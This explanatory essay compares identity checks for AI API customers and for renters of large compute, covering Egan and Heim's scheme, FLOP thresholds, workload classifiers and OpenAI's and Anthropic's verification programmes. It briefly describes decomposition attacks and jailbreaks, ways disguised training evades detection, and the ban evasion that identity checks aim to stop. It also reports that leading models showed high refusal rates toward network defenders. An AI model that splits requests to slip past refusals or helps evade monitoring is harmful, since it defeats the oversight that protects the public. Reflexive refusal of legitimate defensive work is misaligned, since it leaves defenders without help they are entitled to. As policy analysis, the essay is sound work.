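# Verifying who queries AI models and verifying who rents AI compute: two checkpoints compared

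## What each check verifies and where it sits

Know-your-customer (KYC) is the duty, taken from banking, to establish who a customer is, who controls it and whether it poses a known risk. Companies and researchers have proposed applying this duty to artificial intelligence at two points. An API check verifies the identity of a person or organisation querying a finished model through an application programming interface (API), the channel through which customers send requests to a model running on someone else's machines. A compute check verifies the identity of a customer renting large amounts of computing power, typically enough to build a new model.

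Sellers of AI model access and sellers of compute learn very different things about their customers, and much of the disagreement over which check to rely on comes from this difference. People often confuse the two checks, partly because both use terms from banking and partly because some companies, such as Microsoft, sell both model access and compute.

### From rented chips to the end user

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is a convenient example because Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a policy blueprint from May of that year, describes the layers beneath and above it. The bottom layer was the chips, housed in a supercomputer that Microsoft had built for OpenAI's exclusive use in a datacentre west of Des Moines, Iowa. It had more than 285,000 ordinary processor cores and more than 10,000 GPUs, the graphics chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. OpenAI's staff worked on it from San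 Francisco. Microsoft was the compute provider, meaning a company that rents out computing power, and OpenAI was its customer. Compute providers also include much smaller firms. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what compute providers could do for regulators, drew on the privacy policies of chip-rental specialists such as CoreWeave and Lambda Labs as well as those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

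The compute check sits at this point, when a customer contracts for the chips or its use of them grows large. Next comes training, the stage at which a model learns from a large body of data. Engineers measure a training run by its total FLOP, one FLOP being a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Proposals for a compute check commonly start from a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a duty to verify, report or obtain a licence applies. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, drew its reporting line at 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues reckoned that a customer would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days to get there, with the chips running at 34% of their peak speed. (US export controls rate the chips themselves, by total processing performance, or TPP: peak trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the operation.)

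Training produces a file of learned parameters, called the weights. Microsoft calls moving that file from one country to another "trivial". A developer can publish the weights as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer. Otherwise, the developer has to host the model somewhere. Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference. GPT-4 ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud in several countries, on hardware that was costly but less specialised than the Iowa machine. Hosting also takes rented chips, so a compute check could apply a second time, but proposals differ on whether it should. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets inference aside, while Heim's later paper with Fist and others also covers large deployments.

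Customers reach the hosted model through the API. A business's application sends prompts and receives the model's answers, but the business never has access to the weights or the chips. The API check happens when a customer opens an account or asks for a more sensitive capability. The end user often reaches the model through another company's application, such as GitHub Copilot. There may also be a reseller in between, which buys model access or computing power and sells it on. So the customer that an API check identifies may be a company, and only that company knows who is typing. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, often collecting them through the other model's API. Such a developer can be a customer at both checkpoints.

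Microsoft was both a compute provider and a model provider for GPT-4, supplying OpenAI with chips and selling access to the model through its Azure OpenAI Service. Heim and colleagues count a service as compute provision if the hardware is flexible enough for customers to run their own programs, but not if it only gives them access to a ready-made model. A check on compute rental misses developers that use their own datacentres, which is why Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover computing power that a company supplies to itself. People who run open-weight models on their own machines don't use an API, so a check on API customers doesn't reach them.

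### Four tasks under one name

A company that says it "does KYC" may mean that it establishes a customer's identity, screens names against lists, finds the beneficial owner, or monitors what the customer does afterwards. US banking rules distinguish these four checks more carefully than most writing about AI does.

To establish identity, a provider collects a customer's name, date of birth, address and government identification number, then checks them against a document or an independent record. For an organisation, Egan and Heim suggest collecting proof of incorporation and details of the registered office, directors and tax number. These checks show only that the customer exists and is who it claims to be. A month-old company with genuine papers would pass, even though the provider knows almost nothing about its intentions.

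Screening compares the customer's name with a government list, such as the US Treasury's sanctions lists. FFIEC's *Office of Foreign Assets Control*, a chapter of the manual that US bank examiners use, distinguishes the sanctions rules from the list comparison that banks carry out under their customer-identification rule. The sanctions rules rest on different statutes, cover individual transactions as well as accounts, and bind every US person and US-incorporated company. An American AI developer or cloud company is therefore already subject to them, even if no rule requires it to verify identities. Screening checks only the name supplied, so a sanctioned organisation that applies through an unlisted company produces no match.

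Verifiers therefore look for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a customer, whatever name is on the contract. The *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), on customer due diligence (CDD), from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), give the working definition in US banking. A company's beneficial owners are every individual who holds 25% or more of it, directly or through other companies, plus one individual with significant responsibility for running it, so there are between one and five. In FinCEN's example, four people own a customer through two holding companies. Allan counts because he owns 30% of the customer through Company A. Betty counts because her stakes of 20% through Company A and 16⅔% through Company B add up to 36⅔%. Carl and Diane do not count because each owns only 16⅔%, through Company B.

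FinCEN tells customers not to name nominees or "straw men" as owners, but a bank may rely on what the customer's representative reports without investigating the ownership structure itself, unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on the report. Since February 2026, banks also need not repeat the check each time an existing customer opens another account. Under the 25% test, a company owned by five partners with 20% each would name only a manager and no owner. AI companies that adopted this standard unchanged would be relying largely on what a front company told them. Heim and colleagues seem aware of this problem. They point to the "enhanced due diligence" that banks reserve for risky customers, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on the owners, and they think it is practicable for compute because there are few customers at that scale.

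Monitoring begins after a customer has been accepted. FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* lists it as a core requirement, separate from identifying customers, identifying their owners and understanding what the relationship is for. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) makes a similar distinction for AI models. It separates monitoring, which uses automated classifiers or human audit to detect attempts to reach dangerous capabilities, from access restrictions, which limit those capabilities to vetted users. It adds that a user who repeatedly triggers the monitors could lose access. Monitoring can work without knowing who the user is, since a classifier can stop a request from an anonymous account. But a provider that closes an account without knowing whose it was will find it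 much harder to recognise the same person if they return.

### What each provider can see

| | Model provider | Compute provider |
|---|---|---|
| Who the customer is | Account and payment details | Contract and payment details, IP addresses, sometimes identity documents |
| How much it uses | Volume of requests | Type and number of chips, hours of use |
| What it is doing | Prompts, answers and automated flags on both, unless the customer has an exemption | Coarse signs such as power draw, network traffic and how busy the chips are |
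| What stays out of view | End users behind a business customer, and what anyone does with the answers | Code, training data and the content of the work |

A model provider can see customers' activity in more detail than a compute provider can. By default, OpenAI logs API use to monitor for abuse and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the output of classifiers that have scanned them. Approved customers can have their content excluded. Under Zero Data Retention, OpenAI does not keep prompts or responses after processing a request, and the customer becomes responsible for ensuring that its own users follow the rules.

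Automated checks still run on those accounts, but until recently they examined each interaction separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that this is a weakness, because harmful intent often shows only across several interactions, and bad actors may probe repeatedly or coordinate across accounts. In August 2026, the company previewed an automated system that looks for patterns across related interactions and gives OpenAI's staff only the category and severity of an alert, so staff do not read these customers' conversations.

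With the compute provider the picture is nearly reversed. Heim and colleagues, who interviewed six commercial providers, judged that customers can fake much of the personal information they hand over but would find the billing data very hard or impossible to alter. Those data are enough for a useful calculation:

computing budget = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds of use × share of peak speed achieved

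The result is an upper limit on the size of any single training run the customer could have carried out with that provider, and calculating it doesn't require looking at the customer's code.

Providers can ask customers what the chips are for, but Egan and Heim concede that the answer is difficult to verify. Training and inference both use chips intensively, and cloud companies sell privacy as a feature, in some cases with hardware that makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data. Usage patterns offer some help, because a large training run tends to keep tens of thousands of chips at a steady load, with regular traffic among them and little to or from the internet. Heim and colleagues cite an experiment in which classifiers working from a dataset of over 3,000 workloads told ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. But they caution that the workloads came mostly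 from the experimenters themselves, on a small range of hardware, and that a 5% error rate may be too high if every false alarm means a report to a regulator. A customer trying to disguise its work would make the task harder. Even a perfect classifier of this sort could detect only that a large training run was under way, not whether the model was meant for writing advertisements or designing pathogens.

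Identity checks therefore play different roles at the two points. A model provider can often judge a request by its content. Knowing who sent it helps with requests that are innocent from one person and alarming from another, and it helps enforce bans, but identity is one source of information among several. A compute provider knows how much compute a customer uses but almost nothing about what it is for, so it has to infer the purpose from the customer's identity. If the name on the contract belongs to a front, the provider has few other ways to catch the error. Tracing beneficial owners is thus more important for the compute check, while monitoring is more important for the API check, at least where the model provider can still read the traffic.

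The two checks also differ in timing. A compute check can come before a model exists, when there is no dangerous capability to test and perhaps no way to tell whether there will be one. Egan and Heim stress that a provider can cut off rented computing power at any moment, unlike chips that have already crossed a border. But a customer that has already finished training keeps the model's weights. When a model provider closes an account, the customer loses access to the model and keeps only the answers it has saved.

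### Where the ideas came from

Bank KYC took decades to develop. The US Bank Secrecy Act required banks to report large transactions, but according to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce this requirement from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. International efforts began in 1988, when the Basel Committee, a group of national banking supervisors, issued *Prevention of criminal use of the banking system*. It encouraged banks to identify everyone who did business with them, but stated that it was not a legal document. A year later the G7 governments founded the Financial Action Task Force, whose recommendations member countries write into their own law.

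Even so, progress was slow. The Basel Committee's *Customer due diligence for banks* (2001) reported that a 1999 survey had found deficiencies in many countries' KYC policies. The US issued its rule on beneficial owners only in 2016, and banks had until May 2018 to comply, 46 years after the unenforced reporting began. The system is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022.

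The idea of controlling access to models came instead from a debate among AI researchers over whether to publish their systems. Shevlane (2022) argued in *Structured Access* that withholding parts of a model was a poor way to prevent misuse, because users end up knowing either too little to do anything with it or enough to do whatever they like, and because nobody can take information back or stop it from spreading. Hosting the model avoids these problems, because the developer can require a login, vet applicants, monitor use and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an API, partly for commercial reasons and partly from worry about mass-produced disinformation. The chapter's closest parallel is to laboratories that print DNA to order and must screen the orders. Vetting users was one of several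 controls, and Shevlane valued it because it took little effort. A developer who did not want a language model giving medical diagnoses could turn away people who planned to use it for that, rather than remove medical text from the training data.

Microsoft's 2023 blueprint applied the banking term "know your customer" to AI under the label "KY3C". Developers of powerful models should know the cloud their models run on, someone should know the customers, and the public should know which content AI has produced. The blueprint is unclear about who should check the customers. For sensitive uses, it gives the job to the cloud operator, but it describes the customers as those "accessing the model", and a few lines later it suggests that operators report any use of computing power that looks like a large training run. It thus includes both checks without separating them, and Microsoft granted that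 the question of who should collect which customer data needed more thought. Later that year, Egan and Heim proposed a scheme for checking customers of compute providers, and AI companies have since introduced their own identity programmes for model users.

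## The case for verifying who rents large compute

When Egan and Heim proposed their scheme in 2023, US export controls had a gap. The US had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet, and American cloud companies had no duty to find out who was renting. A bill in Congress would have banned such rentals. Egan and Heim opposed a ban, mainly because a government can control a rented chip far better than one that has left the country. They also expected a ban to take business from American providers and push China to build its own capacity.

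### Why rental is a good place to check

*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan's 2023 submission to the US Department of Commerce, compares exporting chips with renting out access to them. After a sale, the government cannot track who owns the chip next, see how it is used, or take it back. Although a few chips matter little, a buyer can combine many small purchases into a cluster unknown to US officials. Rented chips stay in the provider's building, where the provider can meter each customer's use and cut it off. A government working through providers can therefore restrict only the largest uses and change the rules as circumstances change.

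Heim and Egan used this last point to argue against cutting off China as a whole, since the US could always do so later. They reasoned that American developers would probably be the first to build the next generation of models. Executive Order 14110 required those developers to report their safety-test results, so officials would learn of a danger early and providers could close access quickly. The order's repeal in January 2025 removed that source of warning, and with it part of the reason for waiting. Providers can still cut customers off, but this only helps if someone notices in time that a customer is dangerous.

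Heim and Egan think a provider would almost certainly notice a frontier training run. In December 2023 they counted fewer than a dozen developers training near that scale. Each needed more than 10,000 leading chips, all in one cluster because the chips exchange results throughout training. Chips were so scarce that a customer who wanted more than 512 usually had to negotiate, and providers often designed the cluster to suit the customer.

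Heim and Egan argue that a legal duty would be useful even if providers already look closely at such large customers, because companies sometimes do only what the law strictly requires, and a common duty would give the government consistent reports. A credit check is also a poor substitute for an identity check, since a state-backed front company may have excellent credit.

### Converting chip-hours into FLOP

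The claim that few customers rent on this scale is based on the computing-budget formula given earlier: chips × peak speed × utilisation (the share of peak speed achieved) × time. An Nvidia H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation it performs 4 × 10^14 a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. Heim and Egan's example of 48,000 H100s running for 60 days is based on this figure. They estimate that it would cost at least $350 million at $5 per chip-hour.

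Heim and colleagues give a looser estimate of 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. That is 130 million chip-hours, enough for about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. At the same utilisation, 60,000 chips would reach 10^26 in about 57 days.

The $5 hourly rate is a 2023 price. Each $1 change in the rate changes the cost by about $70 million, so the same run would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. The table shows how the figures change under other assumptions. The faster chip and the more efficient training method are illustrative, and all rows except the second assume 40% utilisation.

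| Case | Total FLOP | Chip-hours | Chips for a 60-day run | Cost at $5 an hour | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10^26 | 69 million | 48,000 | $347 million | $139 million |
| H100 at 34% utilisation | 10^26 | 82 million | 57,000 | $408 million | $163 million |
| Chip three times as fast | 10^26 | 23 million | 16,000 | $116 million | $46 million |
| H100, training four times as efficient | 2.5 × 10^25 | 17 million | 12,000 | $87 million | $35 million |
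| Faster chip and more efficient training | 2.5 × 10^25 | 5.8 million | 4,000 | $29 million | $12 million |

A faster chip normally rents for more per hour, so the saving from better hardware would be smaller than in the table. Even the cluster in the last row has 4,000 chips, well above the 512 at which customers usually had to negotiate in 2023.

Faster chips don't undermine a threshold set in FLOP, but more efficient training methods do. On faster chips the run still totals 10^26 operations, so a provider that uses the right peak speed in its calculation will see the customer cross the threshold. With a more efficient method, the developer gets an equally capable model from 2.5 × 10^25 operations and never reaches the threshold.

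The bill can also overstate the size of a run. Developers experiment before the final run, and Egan and Heim estimated that total use could be two to four times what the final run needs. A customer whose account reaches 10^26 may have trained nothing larger than 2.5 to 5 × 10^25. This matters little for an identity check, since the customer is large either way, but it would matter for a rule that applied only to individual models.

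### Egan and Heim's scheme, step by step

The first step is to set the threshold. Egan and Heim suggested setting it at the amount of compute used for the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Two months later, in their submission to the Commerce Department, they backed the executive order's figure of 10^26, which was more than any existing model had used. A customer ordering that much at once would go through the check before getting access. For customers who buy compute gradually, the provider would add up their chip-hours and issue warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached 100% without completing the check would lose access. In the 60-day example, the warnings would come on days 30 and 48, so a provider that waited until the second warning to start the check would have twelve days to find out who owned the customer.

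Next, the provider would collect the information on Egan and Heim's list, which includes the names of senior managers and board members as well as the company documents described earlier. For key staff and every beneficial owner, the provider would record aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number, and check what it could against official registers in the US and abroad. The customer would also explain in general terms what the computing power was for and, where relevant, give details of anyone it sublet the chips to.

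Egan and Heim still expected determined customers to hide behind shell companies. They proposed that a government team carry out its own investigations and spot checks, which seemed manageable with so few customers. This matters because government investigators can draw on intelligence that no cloud company has.

The provider then compares the customer with a government profile of high-risk cases. One obvious sign of risk is being on the US sanctions list or the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods. Other signs are owners, directors or board members with strong ties to a country of concern, internet addresses in such a country, and large flows of data to or from it. The profile also includes unclear funding, a base in a country that the Financial Action Task Force treats as high-risk (in August 2023, North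 Korea, Iran and Myanmar), and a request for far more computing power than developers of current leading models typically use.

Nearly all of these signs concern where a customer or its money comes from, and only the last gives any indication of what the customer might build. The profile is well suited to enforcing export controls, but a reckless American start-up with known investors would probably pass unless its order was enormous. Egan and Heim also wanted the scheme to help with domestic safety, but they relied on possible future rules for that. If Congress made safety practices compulsory, a provider could ask for confirmation that the customer followed them before it rented out the chips.

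After accepting a customer, the provider would watch for expanded contracts and for use that did not fit the declared purpose, such as training by a customer that had said it was only running a finished model. It would keep records of every large request it granted or refused. It would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched the high-risk profile. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme. The unit could order a provider to pause or end a customer's access, and it could fine providers that deliberately ignored their duties. Egan and Heim also suggested rewards for employees who reported violations.

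Providers cannot see what a customer rents elsewhere, so they would have to share information to notice a customer that split its work among them. But competitors that exchange customer data risk breaking antitrust law. Egan and Heim asked for official guidance and cited a 2014 precedent in which US antitrust authorities said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. They also suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest.

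Finally, government and industry would review the threshold regularly. It might have to come down as developers learned to train with less compute, or go up if society got better at coping with capable models. Egan and Heim did not explain how officials should choose the new number. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that regulators give new models a broad set of tests and lower the threshold whenever one reaches a given score with less compute than the previous best. Because such tests are imprecise, regulators would add a substantial safety margin. On the table's assumption of a fourfold gain in efficiency, a threshold of 10^26 would fall to 2.5 × 10^25 or lower. Al Ramiah and colleagues favour a global pause on the largest training runs, and one of them belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, but their method would also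 work for an identity check.

Egan and Heim conceded that the scheme would miss some dangerous models. Some small, specialised models already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons in 2023, and a threshold low enough to include them would burden industry and give officials more information than they could handle. They also worried that regulators, who know much less about the technology than providers do, might not notice when a provider was neglecting its checks. And if the US acted alone, customers could move to providers in countries with looser rules. They thought even a national scheme would be useful at first because of America's large share of the market, but that it would need international support to last.

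### Four roles for a compute provider

In a 2024 paper, Heim and colleagues made the identity check part of a larger plan in which compute providers would help implement AI rules as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

As securers, providers protect models and data from theft. They already lock their buildings, isolate customers from one another and run firewalls. Heim and colleagues thought these measures were enough to stop opportunistic thieves if customers were careful too, but not government-backed hacking groups, so they wanted stricter standards for providers whose hardware can train frontier models.

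Record keeping requires the least change, since providers already store most of the relevant data for billing. It is mostly useful after something has gone wrong, when investigators want to know who trained a model and where. Heim and colleagues would leave most records with the provider until an authority had legal grounds to ask for them.

Besides confirming who a customer is, a provider can estimate how much compute the customer has used and judge what kind of work it is doing. Heim and colleagues call these compute accounting and workload classification. If a developer claimed, for example, that it had used its chips for several small models rather than one large one that it would have had to report, the provider could check whether the pattern of use fitted that claim. Without seeing the customer's code and data, however, the provider cannot confirm which data went into the model or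 whether the developer ran a required safety test. Confidential computing, which relies on protected hardware, might eventually let a customer prove a particular fact about its work without showing the provider anything else, but in 2024 nobody had fully validated it for this purpose.

A provider acts as an enforcer when it refuses or withdraws access. It could withhold chips until a developer proves it has told the government about a planned run, or slow a job down during an inquiry. Heim and colleagues wanted to keep this role separate from verification because the reason for cutting off a customer may come from the police or an intelligence agency rather than from the provider's own checks. A provider can easily close an account, but in 2024 it could not block one particular model and leave the rest of the account open unless it could see the customer's code or data.

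Heim and colleagues recognised that this plan puts a lot of trust in providers. Google trains models in its own data centres, and Microsoft and Amazon have large financial stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. A provider that gains from its customer's progress has a reason to file false reports or ignore violations. Regulators would therefore need a way to check providers, and Heim and colleagues proposed outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps provider licences.

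### Telling training from inference without reading customer data

Hardware must do about three times as much arithmetic to train a model on a piece of text as to run inference on it. In each training step, the model processes a batch of examples, and software then calculates how each parameter contributed to the errors and adjusts the parameters slightly. Inference needs only the processing step. The error calculation takes about twice as much arithmetic as processing the examples.

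In a large run, thousands of chips go through these steps together, each on its own share of the data, and pool their corrections before the next step. This produces the steady load and regular internal traffic described earlier. By contrast, a company serving a finished model to the public sends a constant stream of answers to many internet addresses, and its chips are less busy at night. It can also spread the work over small groups of chips in different data centres. The provider can see all this without opening a customer's files.

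Electrical engineers describe a similar contrast for reasons unrelated to regulation. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of power problems, training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, while the load from inference varies randomly.

Heim and colleagues proposed that providers record known jobs on each type of cluster capable of frontier training and use the recordings to build an automatic classifier. Customers would declare what they were doing, the classifier would check the declaration, and staff would follow up on doubtful cases. However, the experiment they cited in support showed that model designs could be told apart, not that training could be told apart from inference. Three studies from 2026 tested the distinction between training and inference directly.

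*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) is the study closest to a cloud provider's situation. Rahman and Tajdari took nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power draw, temperature and memory use, and sampled them once a second. Their classifier learned from 1,404 runs on nine chip models to separate training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. Its accuracy on undisguised jobs was above 99% when they tested it on a chip model that was not in its training data, which partly answers Heim and colleagues' worry about the narrow range of hardware in earlier work.

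The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training. A provider with 1,000 inference jobs would get about 30 false alarms, which is tolerable if the provider responds to each only by asking the customer about it. The provider can require stronger evidence before raising an alarm to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more training.

A regulator that doesn't trust the provider would want its own instruments. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for five seconds at a time. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on AI models that were not in their classifier's training data. The moment when a model's parameters change was especially easy to recognise. But someone has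 to install the probe next to the chip and guard it.

Metering a whole building's power would be far less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method that looks for the rhythm of training steps, roughly one a second, in a facility's total power draw. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. But the data were simulated, and other computing work with a similar rhythm also sets off the detector.

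Deliberate disguise lowered detection rates in all three studies, and in Rahman and Tajdari's hardest cases the classifier recognised only 43% to 87% of training. None of the researchers worked on a real frontier cluster. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips per machine, but they found training across several chips easier to detect than training on one. This gives some reason to expect that large runs would be easier to detect. On this evidence, a provider can probably recognise a large, undisguised training run from data it already has. No one has yet shown that such detection is reliable enough to justify cutting off a customer without further inquiry.

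### The objection about inference

A scheme built around training seems to ignore the stage at which people use and misuse a model. Egan and Heim set inference aside because their subject was AI development, but they added that oversight of computing power for deployment might become a useful policy later.

Heim and colleagues included large deployments because the compute a customer uses for inference indicates how many copies of a model it is running and how fast. If the model can cause harm, more copies can cause more of it. They imagined providers refusing to host a model that lacked a required licence, but in 2024 a provider could not identify such a model without inspecting the customer's workload.

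The distinction between training and inference may also be weakening. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that developers can increasingly improve a model's results by using more compute when it answers, which makes a threshold on training compute a weaker guide to what the model can do. If the two workloads also start to look alike in the hardware, classifiers will have more trouble telling them apart. According to the same paper, nobody has yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference compute.

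An identity check is less exposed to this problem than a rule about training runs. Egan and Heim's threshold is based on the chip-hours on a customer's account, and 48,000 H100s running for 60 days at 40% utilisation use the same amount of compute whether they are training a model or answering questions. The provider would have to identify the customer either way, and would need to tell training from inference only if the law treated them differently.

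The scheme would not cover small-scale inference. A customer who rents eight H100s to run an open-weight model at 40% utilisation would need about 990 years to reach 10^26 operations, so no plausible cut in the threshold would bring that customer into the scheme. Egan and Heim did not intend to cover such customers, and left the risks from smaller users and smaller models to other safeguards.

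## The case for verifying who queries deployed models

Supporters of an API check start with the small customers that Egan and Heim left to other safeguards. Someone who wants a language model's help to break into a company's network doesn't need to train one. At 2023 prices, a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $350 million, whereas anyone can open an account with a model provider for little or nothing. Most people who could misuse AI therefore never come near a compute threshold. But unless the model they want is open-weight, they have to send their requests to whoever hosts it, and the host, unlike a compute provider, can read those requests.

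Supporters also argue that a provider that doesn't know its customers has to set one limit for everybody. A strict limit stops honest specialists from doing their work, while a loose one gives criminals the same help as the specialists. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many network defenders were meeting high refusal rates from all the leading models. A provider that verified identities could give these defenders more help while still refusing strangers, so some customers have their own reasons to want verification.

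### The same question from two people

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues that a provider often cannot tell from the text of a request whether to answer it. For example, a vaccine researcher needs to know which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise, and so does someone who hopes to make a virus that antibodies miss. Refusing the request would turn away the researcher, while answering it might help the other person.

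Developers already have several ways to limit what a model gives out, but none of them solves this problem. They can try to remove the knowledge from the model, but that takes it away from everyone. They can train the model to weigh the context of a request, or put separate classifiers around it, but the user supplies the context and can make it up. A patient attacker can also succeed without lying, by splitting a project that the model would refuse into ordinary questions that it will answer, which researchers call a decomposition attack. Better defences against jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, would not stop this, because each question is acceptable by itself.

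Wybitul proposes asking users for credentials. Experts in a field would sort its sensitive knowledge into categories and choose a credential for each. In the paper's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge stays open to all, protocols for CRISPR gene editing require an ID check, and the question about surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. As the model writes an answer, the system checks which category it falls into. A user without the right credential gets a refusal and a note on how to obtain access. When the category is unclear, the system might allow the answer but log it more fully and review it.

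An ID check costs less than $2 per user, and Wybitul values it mainly as a deterrent and for the record it creates. Unlike an ID check, a biosafety certificate indicates whether the person ought to have the knowledge, because another institution has already judged the holder fit to handle dangerous organisms. The AI company would therefore rely on that institution's vetting in the most sensitive category. Wybitul concedes that some countries have no equivalent certificates, so honest researchers there would need a manual process.

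The proposal is a concept, and Wybitul tested no part of it. Its most original component would confine some of a model's knowledge, such as virology, to a separate module. Activating the module would trigger the credential check, so an attacker who kept it off to avoid the check would also lose access to the knowledge. Nobody has built this. Adapting existing classifiers is more practical, though a classifier much weaker than the model it monitors can miss things.

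Wybitul correctly argues that if a provider asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, users can only gain, since anyone who declines is refused, as before. Wybitul also argues that safety need not suffer, but this assumes verification strict enough to stop nearly every bad actor, and the paper gives no evidence on how strict that would have to be.

The other argument concerns questions that models now answer freely. Using Anthropic's published data on Claude usage, Wybitul estimates that a check on every pathogen-related question would affect 0.85% of queries. One of Anthropic's existing safety systems wrongly refuses about 0.5%. The 0.85% estimate is deliberately high, because a real scheme would restrict only some of these questions. But it is an average over all Claude users, most of whom never ask about pathogens, so a microbiology student might run into the check every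 working day.

### Choosing whom to trust

In 2025, policy researchers developed a related idea for cybersecurity called "differential access". They argued that when developers decide whether to release a capability, they focus on how attackers might misuse it and seldom consider which defenders could use it safely. They proposed that developers promote low-risk capabilities widely, manage access to riskier ones through stricter KYC and finely set permissions, and restrict the most dangerous to a few users. At the strictest level, only the developer and the government would use the model directly. Its operator would carry out mock attacks on other organisations' systems as a service and give them only the results.

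Under this proposal, developers would check not only that an applicant is honest but also how securely it can handle the tool and how many others depend on its work. A small business might be honest and still fail the other two tests. Schools and hospitals suffer constant ransomware attacks but often lack the staff to use such tools, so developers might do better to equip the software suppliers and security firms that protect them. Developers would thus use the API check to decide who gets a scarce capability first, not just to keep criminals out.

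Supporters of verifying users have a reason to move quickly, because attackers may get similar abilities from open-weight models or by stealing a closed one. If every provider refused defenders, they would then face these attackers without comparable tools. This is a good argument for giving defenders more access, but a weaker one for verification, which withholds little from an attacker who has another source.

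Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind give vetting a smaller role. They would first test whether a model has a dangerous capability, then limit that capability to vetted users. They would combine this with monitoring, security against theft, and training the model to refuse, so that no single layer has to stop everyone. None of the three proposals reports a trial of user vetting, so none shows how much misuse it prevents. AI companies have since begun vetting their own customers, which is the closest thing to a trial.

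### From sign-up to appeal

A customer normally opens an account with contact and payment details, and the identity check comes later, if at all. OpenAI may require verification before a customer can use certain models, features or programmes, according to its help page *API Organization Verification*. Anthropic is less specific. According to its page *Identity verification on Claude*, a user may be asked for verification when trying to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and legal reasons. Anthropic's early wording, quoted in TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*, mentioned only verifying individuals, but the company has since added businesses.

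Both companies ask an individual for a physical, government-issued photo ID and sometimes a selfie, which Anthropic specifies must be live. The selfie is meant to show that the user is the person on the document, so that a stolen passport alone is not enough. Neither company accepts scans, photocopies or digital IDs. Anthropic leaves the images with Persona, an outside verification company, and can view them there when needed, for example during an appeal.

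Organisations have to supply more. Anthropic asks for a legal name, address and registration number, and the ID of the person applying. OpenAI may also ask for official documents, a description of what the organisation does, and proof that the applicant may act for it. It may check these against business or tax records and carry out "compliance or risk screening". Neither company lists beneficial owners among the details it asks for, although OpenAI's screening could include them. This is a light check compared with the compute scheme that Egan and Heim proposed, and a front company might well pass it.

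Passing verification unlocks only the capability in question. OpenAI warns that approval for one product doesn't necessarily activate another and that some models need a separate review. Once a user passes, any logs the provider keeps are tied to an identified person's account.

Linking an account to a person makes a ban harder to evade. A user banned from an anonymous account can return with a new email address and perhaps a new payment card, both easy to get. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation and may block someone who tries to verify more. To get another verified account, a banned user would need someone else's identity document and, if OpenAI asks for a selfie, that person's face. How much this costs in practice depends on the trade in fraudulent accounts.

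A banned user could still return. OpenAI tells customers who fail verification that they can keep the access they already had, and Anthropic checks only some users. Someone who has lost a verified account could therefore open an ordinary one under a new email address and use the standard models. Verification can keep that person away from restricted capabilities, but the provider would have to verify everyone to keep them out altogether.

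The two companies also treat mistakes differently. A Claude user whose document fails can try again and then write to Anthropic, and a banned user can ask its safeguards team to investigate. OpenAI's staff cannot override a verification result by hand and will not explain it, so a company rejected by mistake may never learn why. A customer can appeal only if the notice offers that option.

### How OpenAI uses identity in security work

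OpenAI has gone furthest in using identity to decide what a model will do. Its programme began as a pilot in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) explained that a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from a programmer who wants to fix them or from someone who wants to exploit them. Automated monitors would look for suspicious activity, and people doing risky but legitimate work could verify their identity to be interrupted less often.

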